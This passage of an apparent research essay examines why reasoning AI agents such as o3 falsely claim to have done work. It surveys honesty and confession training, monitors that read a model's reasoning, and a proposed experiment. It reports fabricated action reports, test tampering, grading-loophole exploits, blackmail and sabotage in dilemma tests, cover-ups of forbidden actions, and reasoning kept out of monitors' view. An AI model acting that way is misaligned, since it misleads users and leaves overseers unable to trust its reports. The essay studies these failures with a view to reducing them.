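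The fabrications may come partly from pretraining. People often write online that they ran code on their laptop or pasted the wrong number, and a model that learns to continue such text can produce the same claims. This accounts well for details such as the MacBook and the clipboard. But GPT-series models presumably learn from such text too, and they made fewer false claims, so pretraining alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

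Models also vary widely when they answer without a separate reasoning step. Yin and colleagues asked models to use a tool that wasn't available. Llama 3.1 8B invented the tool or its output in 62.5% of cases, and Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off did so in 4.1%. These figures don't isolate the effect of pretraining, because both models had been through post-training, which had also taught Qwen3-8B to reason when that mode is on.

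The evidence doesn't identify a single cause. Pretraining may supply the phrases o3 uses to claim actions it didn't take, rewards may make it more likely to use them, and losing its earlier reasoning may make it harder for o3 to answer follow-up questions truthfully.

### Longer tasks with less honest reports

METR put o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half, longer than any other public model's at the time. METR scores the agent's work, so a false message about that work would not normally lengthen the horizon. In roughly 1% of attempts, o3 tried to game the test instead of doing the task, and when this worked, METR counted the attempt as a failure.

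A model can get better at long tasks and worse at reporting them because the two depend on different parts of the reward. If tests check whether programs work, training strengthens habits such as persistence that produce working programs. If nothing checks the model's reports about its work, training does not directly favor accurate ones, and it may weaken honesty if confident claims tend to accompany success.

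Yin and colleagues saw both changes in one experiment. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tool tasks, with and without a written reasoning step before each action.

| Training | Score on tool tasks | Invents a tool when none is available | Misuses or invents a tool when given the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.22 | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 0.28 | 41.4% | 63.6% |
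| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 0.45 | 90.2% | 100% |

The model trained with reasoning also became more capable, with its score on a separate test of multi-turn tool use rising from 13.6% to 23.5%. Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step matters more than reinforcement learning. But the version with reasoning also improved far more on the training tasks, so more effective training may explain some of the extra invented tools. The test of invented tools covers only single steps, and a 7-billion-parameter model may behave differently from o3.

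Neither this experiment nor o3 shows that the two changes must go together. When Yin and colleagues trained their model further to prefer honest replies, the share of cases in which it invented missing tools fell from 90.2% to 55.8%. Its score also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34, but stayed well above its starting level. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-8B raised the rate of invented tools only from 4.1% to 5.4%, although misuse of a wrong tool rose much more, from 36.2% to 56.8%.

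Comparisons between leading models don't show a fixed trade-off either. o3 scored lower than o1 on Apollo's tests of scheming, although it hallucinated more on PersonQA. In AI Village, Claude 3.7 Sonnet claimed to have sent emails and set up shop pages that didn't exist, while the project called Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model, its most honest agent so far. The project based that judgement partly on a sample of just seven outreach emails. Later reasoning models provide stronger evidence, since they have longer time horizons than o3 but lower measured rates of deception.

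## Honesty training as a separate cause of steadier behaviour

OpenAI trained GPT-5, one of these later models, to admit when it couldn't do something. One hypothesis is that such training also helps agents run longer, because an agent that admits its failures keeps a record it can rely on later. Larger models, rewards for finished tasks and better scaffolds don't guarantee that an agent will admit its failures, as o3 showed.

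### How an honest note could lengthen a run

Suppose an agent tries to run its tests at step 40 and the test server is down. If it notes "all tests pass", its next summary will probably repeat the claim, and by step 200 the agent will have built a lot on code that may not work. When something finally breaks, it will look for the fault in the newer code, because it recorded that the older code passed. If it notes "tests not run, server down" instead, it can run them once the server is back. A memory tool or a good summary would preserve the false note as well as the accurate one.

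Task rewards alone give the model little reason to report failure honestly. On a task that no agent can finish, every rollout earns the same reward, however the model reports the failure. To teach the model to admit failure, developers have to reward the admission itself.

Honesty could also make runs shorter. An agent that recognizes an impossible task will stop early, and one that has learned to admit defeat too readily may abandon tasks it could have finished. If the hypothesis is right, agents should therefore finish more work per attempt, but not necessarily run for more hours.

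### How OpenAI trained GPT-5 to admit failure

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training the model on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarding it for admitting this. The tasks came from settings in which earlier reasoning models had often been deceptive. Some coding tasks had an obstacle the agent couldn't remove, such as missing network access. In other tasks, OpenAI switched off the tools or made them return error codes. A third group lacked something the model needed, such as the image a user was asking about.

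OpenAI then compared o3 with gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering. The company counted a reply as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies, coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive replies, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive replies, chart questions with the image removed | 87% | 9% |
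| Replies flagged as deceptive, sample representing real use | about 4.8% | about 2.1% |
| Unanswerable questions recognized, AbstentionBench (higher is better) | 44% | 53% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training, so they may overstate how much more honest the model is elsewhere. AbstentionBench comes from outside OpenAI and covers a wider range of faulty questions. The share of these questions that the model failed to recognize as faulty fell only from 56% to 47%.

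The figures for real use come from a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. On an internal dataset, 81% of its flags were correct and it caught 84% of deceptive conversations. Its accuracy may differ on ordinary traffic, where deception is probably rarer. The newer model did worse in one category, leaving out sources when its instructions required them, although in many of those cases it had no relevant source to cite.

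Even the smaller improvements could matter when an agent runs for a long time. If honesty training cut the 1% rate of false entries in the earlier example by the same proportion as in OpenAI's coding test, to 0.36%, the chance that all 300 entries in a record are true would rise from 5% to 34%. This is only an illustration, since OpenAI measured replies to users and not entries in an agent's notes.

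### Fewer failures to hide

GPT-5 is also more capable than o3, so it may deceive less simply because it fails less. The rate of false success claims is the product of two others:

false success claims = share of attempts that fail × share of failures the agent misreports

The drop in false claims in real use, from 4.8% to 2.1%, could have come from models failing less often, without their becoming more honest about their failures. An agent that fails 40% of its tasks and misreports a tenth of those failures makes false claims in 4% of attempts. If a better model fails only 20% and still misreports a tenth of its failures, the rate falls to 2%.

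The missing-image test is much harder to explain by greater capability, because neither model can see the chart, so skill at reading charts doesn't help. The fall from 87% to 9% must come mostly from what the models do when they can't answer. A more capable model might be better at noticing that the image is missing, but o3 was also a strong model, and a missing image is easy to notice.

OpenAI's smaller models also show that a model can become more willing to admit ignorance without becoming more capable. On SimpleQA, the test of general facts, o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, while its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and only 26% wrongly. If these are shares of all questions, the newer model declined about half of them and the older one almost none. Greater knowledge can't explain the change, because the newer model answered no more questions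 correctly. However, this comparison covers false facts, not false reports of actions.

So part of the improvement in honesty seems separate from capability. OpenAI's reward for admitting failure may not have produced all of it, since GPT-5 and o3 also differ in the rest of their training. OpenAI doesn't report results for a version of GPT-5 without the honesty training.

### Training a model to confess

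OpenAI's later *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early proof of concept for getting models to disclose broken instructions and unintended shortcuts. After answering, the model writes a "confession" about how well it followed its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty. OpenAI compares this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can report itself without losing the reward for its original answer.

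Keeping the two rewards separate gives the model a reason to confess. Suppose a model passes a coding task by tampering with the tests, which earns it a task reward of 1. An honest confession earns another 1, for a total of 2, while a false denial that the judge detects earns nothing more. If the model lost its task reward by confessing, it would end with a total of 1 either way and gain nothing from honesty.

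Confession training leaves the reward for tampering in place, so it doesn't discourage the misbehaviour itself. It also depends on a judge that can recognize an incomplete confession. If a model leaves out a fault that the judge can't find, training may reward the omission. OpenAI expects honesty to be easier for the model than lying, which is plausible when a lie would need a consistent cover story. This is less clear for omissions, which take no effort.

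Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-5 Thinking, according to the news summary *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*. They tested it on invented facts, ignored instructions, hidden goals and exploited grading loopholes. The trained model often confessed to things it had concealed in its main answer.

That result is encouraging for monitoring, but it also means the main answer can stay false. A confession written at the end comes too late to help the run it describes. A scaffold could instead prompt the agent for a confession before each compaction and attach it to the summary, so the agent resumes work with a list of the steps it skipped. This might lengthen runs, but OpenAI's tests measured whether the confessions were honest, not how well an agent could continue from them.

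### Whether the training carries over

An agent on a long run will meet failures that no training task included, so honesty training can steady it only if the honesty carries over to new situations. The best evidence on whether it does concerns other kinds of misbehaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which an AI agent in a fictional dilemma can get what it wants by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them.

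Training the model on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the responses so that the assistant also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a dataset nearly three times as large brought it to about 1%.

Training on 3 million tokens of careful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like examples. The advice examples did not resemble the test, and the assistant never had to choose an action of its own in them. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour.

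Two commercial models show the same difference. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations unlike its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the broader methods. This is a reason for caution about GPT-5's results on missing images and broken tools, because those tests also resemble its training.

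The researchers also explain why Claude 4's earlier safety training had failed. Nearly all of it used ordinary conversations without tools, and good behaviour there did not reliably carry over when the model acted as an agent. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations helped slightly, even though the model didn't need the tools. If honesty works the same way, a model that readily admits ignorance in a chat could still write false notes during a coding job.

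Kutasov and colleagues gave four versions of a small Claude model different alignment training, then the same reinforcement learning, and the better-aligned versions kept their advantage. However, this reinforcement learning trained the models to avoid harm. Reinforcement learning on long coding tasks, where a false report might be rewarded, would be a harder test. The researchers don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating.

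In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents look for training methods that would fix ten known failures, including deception, in small open models. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen, in multi-turn conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap Anthropic had set as the target, compared with 20% for experienced human researchers.

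These methods didn't reduce the models' capabilities, but the honesty training that Yin and colleagues tried made their small model worse at tool tasks, so whether training reduces capability evidently depends on the method. For the hypothesis to hold, the models would have to become better at long tasks, and Anthropic's result shows only that they became no worse at their tasks.

Lindsey (2026), who works at the same company, is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions cases in which Claude and other AI systems tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. His view is compatible with the two studies, which picked out the methods that carried over best, but it is a reason not to assume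 that any given round of honesty training will still have an effect 500 steps into an unfamiliar task.

### False claims about finished work in newer models

Recent Claude models seem to report their work more accurately. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists large reductions in important omissions, invented inputs and misleading claims about the model's own actions. For the next generation, Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports, citing the system card, that 4.6% of the newer model's code summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

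The two models behind the fourteenfold drop come from different product lines, and the newer one is much more capable. If the test includes tasks that a better model can finish, some of the drop comes from having fewer failures to report.

The same model still misreported its work in everyday use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a blog post about the system card, describes six recurring kinds of failure from 886 of Anthropic's internal sessions. Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. The post attributes these failures to poor judgement and a lack of diligence rather than a lack of ability.

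In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to falsely claim to have completed a task, invent inputs or ignore explicit constraints. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to say something it knew was false when the harm seemed low. It also declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5.

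A model can therefore become more honest in some ways and less honest in others. For long runs, accurate reports of finished work probably matter more than resisting an instruction to lie, because the agent relies on those reports later. A general honesty score could get worse while the agent's notes became more reliable.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking repeats the deception tests introduced with GPT-5. It also adds two behaviours that OpenAI had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking and classes as deceptive: asking for unnecessary confirmation and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. Asking for unnecessary confirmation could directly shorten a run, because an agent working alone has nobody to answer it.

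An agent can also report every action truthfully and still misjudge the value of its work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work in a biology exercise. If an agent records such a variation in its notes as a promising result, it may spend days pursuing it. Training a model to admit when its tools are broken wouldn't necessarily correct this error.

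These trends are getting harder to verify. OpenAI's figures for real use depend on reading the model's reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A lower rate of detected deception in a newer model could mean that it deceives less or that the monitor misses more. For claims about actions, at least, comparing what the agent says with its tool log avoids this problem.

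### A comparison that would test the hypothesis

None of this work varies honesty training alone and measures how long an agent keeps working successfully. OpenAI compared two different models, and Kutasov and colleagues measured blackmail and similar behaviour. Yin and colleagues came closest, because they added honesty training to a fixed model and measured its success with tools. Success fell, but their tests of invented tools covered only single steps. The harm from a false note may not appear until hundreds of steps later.

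A direct test would give two copies of one model the same reinforcement learning on long tasks. One copy would then practise on impossible tasks with a reward for admitting failure, while the other would get the same amount of extra training with ordinary task rewards. Both would run in the same scaffold, with equal token budgets, on long tasks that a program can check. Researchers would count the tasks each copy finished, the false entries in its notes, and the solvable tasks it gave up on.

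Researchers could also test whether honesty training works by keeping the record accurate. They could add, as a second factor, a scaffold that compares each claim with the tool log and corrects false ones. If the explanation is right, honesty training should help much less with this scaffold than without it. If the benefit were the same either way, the training would be helping in some other way, perhaps by making the agent more careful.

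The experiment would need hundreds of runs of each copy to reliably detect even a ten-point rise in success rate. That many runs is practical for a small open model on tasks of a few hundred steps, but hardly practical for a frontier model working for days. Results from a small model might also be misleading, because a model that rarely gets past step 50 has little chance to be thrown off by a false note it wrote at step 40.
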